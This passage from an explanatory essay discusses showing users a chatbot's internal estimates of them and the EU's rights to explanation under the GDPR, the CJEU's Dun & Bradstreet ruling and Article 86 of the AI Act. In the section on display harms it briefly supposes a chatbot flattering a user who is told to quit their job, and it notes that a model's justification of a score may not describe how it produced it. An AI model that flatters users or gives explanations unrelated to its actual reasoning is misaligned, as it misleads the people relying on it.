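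This argument shows that visibility is not sufficient, but it may still be necessary. Some faults would be hard to find without access to the internals. TalkTuner also let its users act on what they saw by changing the chatbot's estimates of them. Auditors could examine internals that users can't understand, and regulators could require changes. On this view, users may be owed an inspection by someone competent and independent, and a clear account of the findings.

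### Possible harms of a display

The wording of a display can mislead users. If it presents a score as "The model wants you to stay", a lonely user might take it as a sign that the chatbot cares about them. "Caution score: high" is closer to what researchers measured. Everyday words are easier to understand than technical ones, and people do say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold without attributing a mind to it. But the same words seem riskier on a chatbot's display, because people discuss personal matters such as their marriages with chatbots.

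Displays can also expose personal traits. TalkTuner's users were uneasy about seeing the chatbot's estimates of them, and a partner or manager who glances at the screen could see that the chatbot has classified the user as poor or poorly educated, rightly or wrongly. To show such an estimate, the company first has to calculate it, and could then store it, use it for advertising or lose it in a data breach. Without the display, the information might exist only as a pattern in the activations that nobody had decoded.

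However, users can't correct an estimate they don't know about. A company could reduce the risk by calculating estimates only when the user asks for them and deleting them afterwards.

Finally, a display can shift work and blame onto users. Ananny and Crawford object that transparency often leaves individuals to find information, interpret it and decide what it means. If a flattery gauge showed a high reading when a chatbot told someone to quit their job, the company might argue that the user was careless to follow the advice. Bus passengers don't have to inspect the brakes, even if the company lets them look. A chatbot company can test its model on thousands of conversations and retrain it, while a user sees only their own. Offering a readout to curious users is reasonable, but it can't replace the company's own checks.

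### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

European Union law already entitles people to some explanations. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software makes a decision about them without human involvement. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, as the refusal of a loan does.

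Legal scholars disagreed for years about whether this meant an explanation of the person's own case. Vaassen, following other scholars, wrote in 2022 that it did not. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) took a different view in February 2025.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, concerned a woman whose mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain data about her equal weight. According to the Austrian court, the information she received even suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by that court thought Dun & Bradstreet should give her the data it had used, the mathematical formula, and the value it had assigned to her for each factor, along with a list of scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the information.

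The judges held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. They reasoned that the GDPR also lets people contest automated decisions, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons. The judges ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is "sufficiently concise and intelligible", and that a company must explain a decision even if the calculation is complicated.

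They suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to what Vaassen recommends, and to the contrastive explanations that Miller found people prefer.

The requirement to explain what was "actually applied" would matter if a company used a language model to score people. The model's justification of its score would probably not be enough, since it might not describe how the model produced the score. The company could instead test which changes to a person's application affected the score.

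Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that in such cases they must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever trade secrets were at stake was incompatible with the GDPR.

### The right to an explanation under the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, also entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including systems for hiring and for assessing credit. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental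 rights.

The right also covers decisions that involve a human, so it could help an applicant rejected by a recruiter who had read an AI system's assessment. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, the general starting date in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, an unofficial copy of the Act's timetable. Nobody can use Article 86 yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. When the delay was still a proposal, the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) explained that until those rules apply, no system counts as high-risk, so Article 86 has no practical effect.

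Some people may have to wait longer. If a high-risk system is on the market before the rules start, the Act will generally apply to those who supply or use it only once its design changes significantly. Those who supply or use systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the CJEU's interpretation of the GDPR should also guide Article 86. BEUC wants organisations to explain decisions without being asked, and to give people enough information to recognise a violation and complain about it. That would go further than naming the main elements of a decision, and courts may not interpret Article 86 as requiring so much.

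### Which rights reach chatbots

Neither right to an explanation covers ordinary advice from a chatbot. When someone asks whether to quit their job, they make the decision themselves, and no organisation uses the chatbot's output to decide anything about them.

General-purpose chatbots will also mostly fall outside the high-risk category. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system can't be high-risk if its intended purpose matches none of the uses in Annex III. One of those uses is influencing elections, and European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* notes that the draft excludes general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards against this use.

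The situation changes if an employer uses the same language model to rank applicants. In an earlier case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract, as Arthur Cox explains. An employer who simply follows a model's ranking might therefore owe rejected applicants an explanation under the GDPR.

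| Right | Person who asks a chatbot for career advice | Applicant whom an employer rejects using a model's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| To know that they are dealing with AI (AI Act, Article 50) | Yes, unless it is obvious | Only if they interact with the system |
| To see their personal data (GDPR, Article 15) | Yes | Yes |
| To get an explanation under the GDPR | No | Probably, if the employer relies heavily on the ranking |
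| To get an explanation under the AI Act | No | From 2 December 2027 at the earliest, if the GDPR doesn't already provide one |

The first of these rights dates from 2 August 2026, when the rules on informing users took effect, according to the legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

None of these laws expressly requires a company to show users a model's activations. The right to see personal data might come closest. If a company stored a dashboard's estimate that a user was poor, the estimate would probably be personal data that the user could ask to see. The activations behind the estimate are a less clear case if nobody had turned them into a statement about the user.
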